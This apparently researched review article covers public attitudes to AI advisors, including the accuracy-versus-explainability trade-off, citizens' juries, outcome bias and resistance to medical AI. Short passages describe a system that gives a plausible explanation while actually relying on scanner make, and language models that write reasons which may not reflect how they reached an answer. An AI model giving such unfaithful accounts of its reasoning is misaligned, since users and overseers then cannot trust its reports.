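# Process Legitimacy and Outcome Accuracy in Accepting AI Advice

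## What counts as process, outcome and acceptance

An AI advisor is a system that recommends an answer or action that a person or institution may follow, change or reject. Doctors use such systems to read scans, and banks use them to assess borrowers. People can accept the advice because the reasoning behind it looks sound and fair to them, or because the answers keep turning out right. These two reasons often favor the same system, so people need to ask which matters more only when they conflict.

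A hospital might have to choose between two systems for diagnosing strokes. One is right 95% of the time but gives no reasons, while the other is right 75% of the time and fully explains how it reached each diagnosis. The figures come from the *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), which describes how the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, put this choice to members of the public. Which system should a patient, a doctor and a regulator accept?

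Among 100 patients, the first system gets 5 wrong and the second, which explains its diagnoses, gets 25 wrong. A patient who will never read the explanation has little reason to want the second. A doctor can use the explanations to catch mistakes, but would have to catch 20 of the 25, without overruling any correct diagnoses, to match the first system's accuracy. Doctors are also responsible for what happens next. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this may make them keener on explanations than patients, who are used to relying on someone else's judgment. A regulator is more concerned with where the 95% accuracy figure came from, whether it holds in another hospital or among older patients, and who is responsible for the 5% the system gets wrong.

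The choice is stylized. Van der Veer and colleagues picked the accuracy levels to make the options clear, and they point out that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones, in which case there is no trade-off. The case is still useful because it separates several things that people often conflate when they talk about "trusting AI".

### Terms that come apart

Outcome accuracy is the share of a system's answers that prove correct against a later or independent standard. For a stroke, the standard might be a follow-up scan. For a forecast of a vaccine's effects over decades, no standard exists when someone has to decide. In an essay on supervising machine learning, the research organization Ought describes outcome data for such long-range questions as somewhere between expensive and impossible to get.

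People then have to rely on recognizable reasoning, meaning the kind of reasons or steps they would accept from a competent human. One of Ought's examples is how archaeologists date the first stone tools. No one can go back and check the dates. Archaeologists estimate the age of the sediment around the tools, using traces that the earth's magnetic field left in the sediment's iron-bearing minerals. They trust the resulting date because each step makes sense.

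Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its answers. Researchers differ in how much understanding they require. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, told participants that an AI is explainable if someone can explain its decision in non-technical terms. Van der Veer and colleagues defined a full explanation as one that always lets people trace the system's reasoning from start to end, and a partial explanation as one that shows which variables matter but not how they matter.

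A system can be interpretable without reasoning in a recognizable way. A rule that ranked stroke patients by postcode would be easy to understand, but no competent doctor would accept it. Familiar-looking parts can also mislead. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level, contains a component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Ought notes that training adjusts all the components together to maximize reward, so this one need not contain anything a person would recognize as such a model. People also sometimes claim that a system is opaque when it is not. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccine allocation that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials in charge blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by hand.

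A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the answer, rather than just sounding plausible. Suppose a system correctly reports a stroke and explains that it found a dark area in the left half of the brain, but it actually relied on the make of scanner, which this hospital uses mostly for emergencies. A radiologist might give the same explanation, but it doesn't describe how the system reached its answer. This doesn't harm the current patient, because the answer is right. But if another hospital buys the system because of its explanations and uses that scanner for everyone, the system could report strokes in patients who haven't had one.

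Process legitimacy is people's belief that a decision deserves acceptance because of how it was reached, whatever its result. It depends largely on procedural fairness, which is how fair people find the way of deciding, including whether those affected had a hearing. According to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a 2026 article on how people judge hazards, people who bear a risk imposed by others ask whether they have had a say, whether anyone has given them reasons, and whether the burden is proportionate. Good reasons address only some of these concerns. For example, a bank could give a well-reasoned explanation for refusing a loan without ever having let the applicant correct a mistake in the file.

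### Sound decisions with bad results

People rate a decision differently after learning how it turned out, so legitimacy does not hold regardless of the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once in a version where the operation succeeded and once in a version where the man died. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

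Twenty students is a small sample, and some of them said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings for the success and failure versions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The design change probably explains some of the increase. Even among participants who said outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64.

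Baron and Hershey grant that someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Their students had all the relevant facts, but the user of an opaque AI advisor usually doesn't. When a system gives no reasons, its results are most of the evidence the user has. A long run of results is good evidence, but a single result is poor evidence because a system that is right 95% of the time still fails one patient in twenty.

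### Being right and being welcome

"Outcome" can also mean either accuracy, whether the answer is right, or favorability, whether the person got what they wanted. If a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have defaulted, the decision is accurate but unfavorable to the applicant. Much research that seems to show people caring about outcomes is about favorability.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, that an algorithm had assessed them for a qualification that gives access to better-paid work, but they actually assigned "pass" and "fail" at random. Failing lowered the workers' fairness ratings by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Learning that the algorithm made far more errors for some demographic groups than others lowered them by 0.41.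 Facts about the procedure, such as how much the organization published about the algorithm and whether staff reviewed its decisions, together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

The workers' fairness ratings did not reflect a concern for accuracy. Before seeing the verdict, the workers said whether they expected to pass. Even those who expected to fail rated the algorithm as fairer when it passed them, though that verdict was wrong by their own estimate.

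Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, found much the same in real university courses. One algorithm assigned all the seminar topics, but some lecturers told their students that an AI had done it, while others claimed to have done it themselves. Some lecturers added that the process was fair. Among 329 students, neither the supposed decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness affected fairness ratings. Those ratings rose steeply with how favorable the students found their own topic. The students reported favorability themselves, after the allocation, so part of the link may run the other way, with students happier with their topics because they thought the process was fair.

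Process still matters. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, counts hundreds of studies in which perceived fairness is distinct from satisfaction with the outcome, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that the effect of each depends on the level of the other. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found this dependence in six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, participants imagined that either a human resources manager or an AI system had settled their dispute with a fellow intern over credit for a project. Participants who won rated the two about equally fair, while those who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Choi and Chao think people start to examine who made a decision, and how, once it has gone against them. Esch and colleagues tested for the same interaction and found evidence against it, but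 the loss in their study, missing out on a preferred seminar topic, was fairly mild.

In all three sets of experiments, the algorithm (or supposed algorithm) made decisions rather than giving advice. The ICO distinguishes AI that informs a human decision-maker from AI that makes and delivers a decision with no human involved. European data protection law gives people special rights against decisions made without human involvement when these have legal or similarly serious effects. People can submit to a decision or contest it, but with advice they can also follow only part of it or ignore it. Much of the legal evidence is about decision-makers, so it applies to advisors only where there is some reason to think the difference doesn't matter.

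Nussberger and colleagues described up to twenty uses of AI to 170 people. Half the participants read that the AI recommends, for instance that it "recommends to a doctor what disease a patient might be suffering from", and the other half read that it decides on the doctor's behalf. Both groups gave explainability a median importance of 4 out of 5. The study measured what people say they want from AI in general, and it did not test how they would behave when given a recommendation.

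### Measuring acceptance

Acceptance means following, choosing or submitting to advice or a decision. Researchers measure it, or something close to it, in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

The easiest way to measure how much people value something is to ask them how important it is. Nussberger and colleagues did this for explainability, stipulating that the AI performs accurately. Respondents can answer "extremely important" without giving anything up, whereas a forced choice requires a trade-off. In another of their studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The two methods can give quite different results for the same people. When van der Veer and colleagues asked jurors about matching kidneys to patients, 36% called an explanation at least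 fairly important, but 92% voted for the system that gave none.

Fairness ratings are a less direct measure of acceptance. A defendant can appeal a ruling they think is fair, or comply with one they think is unfair because appealing costs too much. Choi and Chao asked about the two separately, with one set of questions on whether the decision-maker was fair, impartial and free of bias, and another on whether the decision was acceptable.

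Adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow. It is useful because it measures behavior, and a hospital can often calculate it from its records. But a doctor who would have ordered the same treatment without the advice still counts as adhering.

Weight of advice deals with that problem by getting people to commit themselves first. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. The measure is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

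weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

With a first estimate of 40, advice of 60 and a final estimate of 55, the formula gives 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so researchers treat the case as missing. A final estimate of 65 would score 1.25. Researchers usually change scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* follows this practice.

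*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. Averaging two independent estimates is usually more accurate than relying on one, so about 50% is a sensible default weight for advice, but most people give it less.

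A high weight does not prove good judgment. In the example, moving from 40 to 55 gives a weight of 0.75 whatever the true value is, but the move cuts the error from 18 to 3 if the true value is 58 and raises it from 2 to 13 if the true value is 42. The goal for users of an AI advisor is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measures of acceptance cannot show whether users do this unless someone also knows the right answers.

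### From accepting advice to training models

Developers face a similar-looking choice when they build a model. Outcome-based supervision trains or checks a model by judging only its final results. In Ought's example, a business advisor learns from the returns on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and favors whatever looks good in hindsight.

Process-based supervision means training or checking a model by judging its steps or methods. An AI advisor trained this way would learn to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who examines them thoroughly with the help of AI tools.

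Whether the public wants reasons or accuracy doesn't settle whether developers should supervise a model's process or its outcomes. A developer can train a model purely on results and then have it write explanations for its users, or train it on its steps and show users only the answer. The experiments on acceptance vary what people see of a system or hear about it, not how its developers trained it, so their results alone don't show how developers should train models.

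## What people choose when explanation costs accuracy

When researchers ask people about explanation on its own, most say they want it. Nussberger and colleagues asked samples that matched the American and British populations to rate how important explanation was for a list of AI uses. The average rating was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Ratings varied a good deal by use. In an earlier sample, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing photos.

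To see what drives these ratings, they described five uses of AI, including vaccine allocation and hiring, with high or low stakes and scarce or plentiful resources. For example, the flu was either mild or deadly, and the vaccine was either plentiful or scarce. Among 84 participants, high stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

The AI's accuracy made far less difference. Another 261 people rated models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The average rating was at least 3.72 for every model and fell only slightly as accuracy rose. This is odd if people want explanations to catch mistakes, because the 60% model makes four times as many mistakes as the 90% model. Either people also want explanations for other reasons, or they don't think about mistakes when answering a rating question.

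### Giving up one for the other

Preferences shift toward accuracy when explanation makes advice less accurate. Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in all. In the last two, participants used the slider to choose between accuracy and explainability, with negative scores favoring accuracy. The average score was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative American sample of 1,344.

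The size of these numbers depends on how the slider is scored, but the reported test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 for individual answers. The averages are therefore only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly 60% would favor accuracy.

That is a mild preference, considering that the AI at the explainable end is "not at all accurate" and therefore useless as an advisor, however well it explains itself. People who left the slider near the middle may have wanted a reasonable amount of both. The slider also doesn't measure how much accuracy someone would give up for reasons, such as how many extra wrong diagnoses they would accept. And the instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues admit may have made it more attractive.

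High stakes moved people further toward accuracy, even though they also made people rate explanation as more important. These results are compatible. Suppose that when a flu turns deadly, the value someone places on an explanation rises from 3 to 4, while the value they place on a correct decision rises from 4 to 7. They value the explanation more than before, but they also have more reason to give it up for accuracy. The importance rating reflects only the first increase, while the shift toward accuracy reflects the difference between the two increases.

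However, the effect of stakes was small, at 0.12 standard deviations when each participant saw all the versions of a scenario and 0.06 when each saw only one. The effects of scarcity were 0.09 and 0.03. In a further experiment that didn't mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant. People seem to notice how much is at stake mainly when they can compare it with something else.

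Nussberger and colleagues still find the direction of the effect worrying, because participants were most willing to give up explanation where doing so could cause the most damage. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people gain without understanding why they work. A doctor can prescribe an effective drug without knowing its mechanism, but then can't foresee how it will interact with another drug. Similarly, if one opaque system diagnoses patients and another allocates their treatment, the errors could combine in ways that are hard to foresee.

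### What two juries decided

The citizens' juries run by van der Veer and colleagues avoided the extreme end points. Two groups of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days hearing witnesses and discussing four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision that depended partly on who would reoffend. For each use, they chose among the same three systems, including the pair from the opening stroke example, here called A and C. System A follows rules written by people and is less accurate than a human expert. System B, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees and is about as accurate as an expert. System C uses deep learning and is more accurate than an expert.

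The table shows how the 36 jurors voted. Its last two rows show how many called an explanation very or fairly important, and how many said it would matter very much or quite a lot if system C gave almost no explanation.

| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (75%, full explanation) | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| System B (85%, partial explanation) | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
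| System C (95%, no explanation) | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
| Explanation important | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) | 24 (67%) | 26 (72%) |
| Lack of explanation matters | 9 (25%) | 4 (11%) | 22 (61%) | 26 (72%) |

The medical votes were lopsided, but the others were not equally lopsided in the opposite direction. In recruitment, most jurors chose the compromise between accuracy and explanation. In criminal justice, 28 of the 36 jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation, but 21 would not accept 75% accuracy to get a full one.

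Jurors wanted accuracy in medicine mostly because a correct diagnosis saves lives and a good kidney match avoids wasting an organ that someone else could have used. They also doubted that patients would have much use for an explanation. One juror said that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. Another said of the kidney decision, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won", though the comparison is less apt for a patient who doesn't get the kidney.

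Someone turned down for a job can do more with an explanation, and jurors wanted applicants to learn what to improve. They hoped offenders could learn from explanations too, and that explanations would make the decisions easier to discuss. They also thought explanations would help people find bias in the data, a concern nobody raised when discussing strokes.

Some jurors questioned whether accuracy meant much outside medicine. In recruitment, they saw no single best person for the job. One juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". These objections cast doubt on the 95% figure itself. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done, and police records include only the offenses that came to light. Someone who distrusts the data used to measure accuracy has good reason to discount a high score. So some jurors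 who voted for explanation probably doubted the accuracy figure rather than being willing to sacrifice accuracy.

A much larger American experiment also suggests that people don't take performance figures at face value. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, asked about 9,000 people to choose between pairs of decision-makers for pre-trial release and bank loans. Each profile named a human or an algorithm and listed its error rates. When the error rates were equal, respondents on average still preferred humans. The preference came largely from people who believed that humans do better in the real world, while a group of about the same size believed the opposite and leaned toward algorithms. Both groups seem to have relied on their own estimates of performance even though they had been given error rates.

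The juries may have voted differently on the medical scenarios simply because of the witnesses they heard. Those witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. The witnesses for the other scenarios were recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them, and no rejected applicant spoke. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the votes.

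The effective sample is also smaller than the number of jurors, because people who deliberate together for five days don't vote independently. On recruitment, the Manchester jury gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) reanalyzed the juries' findings and argues that they show ambivalence more than clear preferences, and that other measures and forms of explanation could have led to different conclusions. The stroke vote offers some evidence of ambivalence, since a quarter of the jurors said the lack of explanation would matter but only five voted against the system that lacked it.

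Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields rather than give people a right to an explanation of every AI decision. The votes give some support to that conclusion, though a legal right also protects the minority who would want to use it.

### Choosing as the buyer

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 online participants to choose an AI system on behalf of an organization, a decision members of the public rarely make. Each participant read about one of four uses: assessing the risk of an eye disease from images of the retina, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers will repay, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation program. They then chose among three systems with the same accuracy levels that the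 juries had considered, and the same range from full explanation to none.

Participants in the medical group leaned more toward accuracy than the others did. Hunsicker and colleagues report that the odds of choosing a more accurate and less transparent system were 0.53 times as high in hiring and in credit as in medicine, and 0.60 times as high in criminal justice. Inverting the 0.53 figure, they write that the probability of preferring performance was about 1.88 times higher in medicine than in hiring or credit.

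That wording overstates the difference because it treats odds as probabilities. If 41 people in 100 choose a system, the odds are 41 to 59, or about 0.70. If 27 in 100 choose it, the odds are 27 to 73, or about 0.37. The odds are 1.88 times as high in the first case, but the share of people choosing the system is only about 1.5 times as high.

These are in fact roughly the shares that the statistical model implies. Hunsicker and colleagues don't report them, but the published coefficients are enough to calculate them. The model places each person's leaning toward accuracy on a scale with two thresholds. Below −1.07 a person chooses system A, above 0.36 system C, and in between system B. The use of the AI shifts everyone's leaning by a fixed amount, *b*, which is 0 for medicine, −0.63 for credit and hiring, and −0.51 for criminal justice. The predicted share for the opaque system is then

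share choosing C = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.36 − *b*))

This gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.36), or 41%, for medicine and 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.99), or 27%, for credit. The same method gives the other shares. These shares apply to participants who read about error rates rather than accuracy rates and who didn't expect to justify their choice.

| Calculated share | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% | 33% | 41% |
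| Credit, hiring | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Criminal justice | 36% | 34% | 30% |

What the AI is used for hardly changes the share of participants who choose the middle system, but it shifts about one person in seven between the opaque system and the fully transparent one. The difference is real but modest, and most participants would have chosen the same system whatever the use. All the experimental conditions together explained about 4% of the variation in choices.

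Personal traits were at least as informative. People who generally trust automated systems tended to prefer accuracy (a correlation of 0.33), and people who enjoy exploring technology tended to prefer transparency (0.17). Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that a wish for control explains both tendencies.

Two other manipulations had little effect on people's choices. Describing a system as wrong 5% of the time instead of right 95% of the time did not clearly change which one people picked, although the positive wording raised trust in the chosen system by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Telling participants that they would have to justify their decision seemed at first to push them toward accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.45. But the effect was no longer significant without the 106 people who later failed a question about whether the instructions had made them accountable. Hunsicker and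 colleagues decided not to interpret it.

Both the jurors and the online participants cared more about accuracy in medicine than elsewhere, but to very different degrees. Around 90% of jurors chose the opaque system for the two medical uses, compared with a calculated share of 41% in Hunsicker and colleagues' medical scenario (36% to 50% across the four combinations of wording and accountability). Part of the gap may be because a stroke is more urgent than the risk of an eye disease. The jurors also had five days and heard from people whose health was at stake, whereas the online participants spent an average of 131 seconds on the choice.

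People's preferences may also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. In *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions*, a survey experiment by Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz, people who took the perspective of an affected patient favored accuracy more strongly than those who judged as a neutral observer or as the attending physician. Nussberger and colleagues had found no difference between the perspectives of the patient and the person responsible, but they were measuring attitudes to interpretability. A hospital that relies on its own staff's preferences may therefore give up more accuracy for explanation than its patients would.

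### Whether explanations cost accuracy at all

Participants in all three studies were told that better explanations meant lower accuracy. Researchers disagree about how often this is true. Some argue that complex models are more accurate because they can capture patterns that simple ones miss. Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, say that the difference in accuracy is usually negligible and that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand from the start.

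In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this on two public datasets. One task was to predict which of about 1,000 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in and around Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to visit first. For each task they trained three black-box models, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, and four interpretable ones, such as decision trees and linear regression.

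The best black-box model and the best interpretable model differed by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy in both tasks. But a high overall accuracy is easy to reach here, since a baseline that ignored the details of each house already scored 75%. Assessors can visit only a quarter of the houses, so they need to know how many of the houses at the top of the list belong there. On that measure, the best black-box model scored 85% and the best interpretable one 78%. If assessors visited 1,000 houses, the interpretable model would send them to about 70 more wrong ones. For the students, the corresponding scores were equal. Anyone who wants to know how much accuracy an interpretable model loses therefore has to train both kinds and compare them on the measure that the decision depends on.

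Bell and colleagues also tested whether interpretable models are easier to understand than black boxes. They asked 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate to predict a model's output for a particular student or house, and to identify the model's most important feature. On average, people did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a diagram of a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top was the most important, which wasn't always true.

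This result shows less than it may seem to. Someone can correctly guess that a model will flag a student without knowing whether there is a good reason to. All participants also saw a list of the features that mattered most overall, so even the black boxes came with some explanation. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants misunderstood the question about the most important feature. Still, the experiment shows that publishing a model's workings doesn't guarantee that users will understand them.

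Both datasets were tables with a few dozen columns. A short formula that a doctor could follow is unlikely to make good use of the millions of pixels in brain scans and images of the retina. Credit decisions, however, usually rest on tables of records, as do many predictions of reoffending. If Bell and colleagues' results apply to these fields, people chose to keep explanations in some of the areas where explanations may reduce accuracy least. Kidney matching also draws heavily on records, so the 33 jurors who gave up an explanation there may have had little accuracy to gain.

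Another possibility is to keep the accurate model and add an explanation afterward. Hunsicker and colleagues point out that such explanations also need validation. Language models make this problem more obvious because they can write reasons for almost any answer. Their users can get an explanation but may have no assurance that it reflects how the model reached its answer. None of the three studies offered participants the option of an explanation without that assurance.

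### Stated and revealed preferences

Small changes in a survey can alter which attribute seems to matter most. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, compares two earlier experiments in which people chose between AI systems with different features. Horvath and colleagues found that accuracy had the largest effect for visa and parking permit decisions, while Ploug and colleagues found that human involvement and explainability mattered more for medical diagnosis. Ploug and colleagues described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better" than a physician, without saying how many more patients would benefit, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons suspects that this wording made accuracy count for less. That may explain why their finding seems to contradict the juries.

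Bogiatzis-Gibbons designed an experiment that gives participants specific error counts. At baseline, for every 100 children referred to social workers, 10 at-risk children have their cases wrongly closed and 10 safe children face an unnecessary investigation. Participants choose between tools that reduce each kind of error by 0 to 10 children and differ in how clearly they explain their predictions. From many of these choices, a researcher can estimate how many missed children people would accept in exchange for an explanation, which isn't possible with a slider or a three-way vote.

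Even a well-designed survey measures stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, rather than revealed preferences, which are what they choose when the choice has consequences. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that people tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical questions, possibly more so for public goods. The defense of such surveys is that most people will never buy an AI system, so there are no real purchases to study. Nussberger and colleagues make a similar case, adding that governments are setting policy before systems with different degrees of interpretability are widely available. On this view, a survey is good evidence of what the public would endorse but weak evidence of what a person would do with a particular recommendation. Nussberger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people avoided relying on an opaque system that recommended jokes, even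 though they knew it outperformed humans.

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) gave participants a choice about explanations that had real consequences. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender issuing real $10,000 loans. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get the money. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when one was also available.

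Chan concludes that participants with money at stake preferred not to know whether the AI had penalized non-White or female borrowers. The low figure therefore may not mean that people care less about reasons than they say, even though the explanation wouldn't have made the AI any less accurate. Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were more eager than others to see the prediction. They were also more likely to avoid the explanation, by about 10 percentage points in a version that drew attention to fairness. That gap almost vanished when the explanation left out race and gender. Participants who did learn that the AI had penalized these borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximizing recommendation.

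*Explanations on Mute* describes a second experiment, in which people failed to see an explanation's value. An AI labeled a loan high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the label if the gap had caused it and take it seriously if something else had. Instead, the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when participants were walked through this reasoning.

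*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) offers an account that covers both experiments, in which people seek information according to how they expect it to affect their actions, feelings and understanding. A stroke patient can't do much with the reasons for a diagnosis, but a rejected applicant can use the reasons for a refusal, which fits the jurors' votes on recruitment. A loan officer on a bonus expects the reasons to be uncomfortable, and the borrower, who would gain most from someone reading them, doesn't get to decide whether anyone does.

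## Medicine: why patients and clinicians accept or resist opaque advice

The jurors who gave up explanations in medicine had some good reasons. A biopsy, a later scan or the course of an illness can show whether a diagnosis was right. Patients have long relied on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Errors in either direction can also harm patients, because a missed cancer can kill and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

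The person using the advice often can't check it. A developer can test a system on thousands of old scans from patients whose outcomes are known, but a doctor reading a new scan may never learn what happened to the patient. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists at a large American hospital. In the breast imaging department, feedback on patients' later health was so incomplete that nobody could say whether the doctors were right to ignore their AI tool. The doctors could rely on published accuracy figures or on whether the advice made sense to them.

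### The fear of being treated as an average patient

Many patients prefer a human provider to an equally good AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use a health service if an AI provided it. People would also pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

They propose that people resist because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI is less able than a human to account for someone's particular characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the care as personalized, when participants considered care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

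This worry is partly justified, because an accuracy of 90% is an average, and a patient with a rare combination of illnesses may belong to a group for which the system is much less accurate. But a doctor's success rate is an average too, and other patients are presumably just as unique. The worry is also partly about outcomes, since these patients want the right answer and doubt that a system's overall accuracy is a good guide to their own case. Reasons could reassure them by showing that the system had taken their details into account, but accuracy figures for patients like them could reassure them too.

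A large enough advantage in accuracy outweighs the reluctance. In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers for a skin cancer screening, an emergency assessment or a pacemaker operation. They rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favored the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, point out that the average was above 4 whenever the second provider was an AI with a better record than the human. The averages were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25 when the AI was slightly better, and 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48 when it was much better.

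In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), Longoni and colleagues say they never claimed that people always reject AI, only that people preferred a better AI to a worse human less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one. Both descriptions fit the data. People treat a provider being an AI as a drawback, like a higher price, and weigh it against accuracy.

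Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Participants chose among providers that differed in type, price and accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%). From these choices, the researchers estimated average effects of −29.78 for an automated provider and 26.54 for accuracy. If the accuracy figure refers to a 3-percentage-point step, an AI would need to be about 3.4 points more accurate than a human to offset the effect of being automated. If it refers to the full 6-point range, the AI would need to be about 6.7 points more accurate.

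Participants' preferences also varied widely. The standard deviation for provider type was 52.23, so if preferences followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have favored the automated provider at equal accuracy and price.

### The doctor as a black box

Patients may also think they understand doctors better than they do. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested this in five experiments with 2,699 people, reported in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. In one experiment, described in Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the process, explained it in writing, and then rated their understanding again.

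People's average rating of how well they understood a dermatologist's decisions fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale after they tried to explain them. For the algorithm, it fell only from 3.99 to 3.83, because people already knew that they didn't understand it. Trying to explain the decisions therefore narrowed the gap by over a third. The remaining gap may reflect real understanding, since most people have seen a doctor look at a mole, or people may still overestimate their understanding of dermatologists after one attempt at explanation.

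Cadario and colleagues then showed some participants a single diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm judges a mole. In one experiment, willingness to use the algorithm was 0.57 points lower than willingness to use the doctor on a seven-point scale when participants saw no diagram, and the diagram removed almost all of this gap. In another experiment, the diagram cut the gap from 1.08 to 0.58 points.

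They also ran two Google ads for a real skin cancer app. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said that it checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and color. The ads appeared 14,013 times, and people clicked on the second nearly twice as often as the first (6.36% versus 3.29%). Clicks are real behavior, but clicking on an ad is very different from acting on a diagnosis.

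Those words contained no information about how often the app is right, and a less accurate app could have used the same ad. The diagram in one experiment described moles by their asymmetry, border, color and diameter, which are signs dermatologists look for. An algorithm trained on photographs may rely on entirely different features. The experiments show that recognizable reasoning makes people more willing to use an AI, but they didn't test whether the explanation has to match how the AI actually works to have that effect.

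### Labels, fluency and good news

Later studies suggest that patients may still mind AI involvement when a doctor is in charge. In the two experiments in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), participants read identical medical advice but were told it came from an AI, a physician, or a physician working with an AI. Those who thought an AI had been involved, even alongside a physician, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

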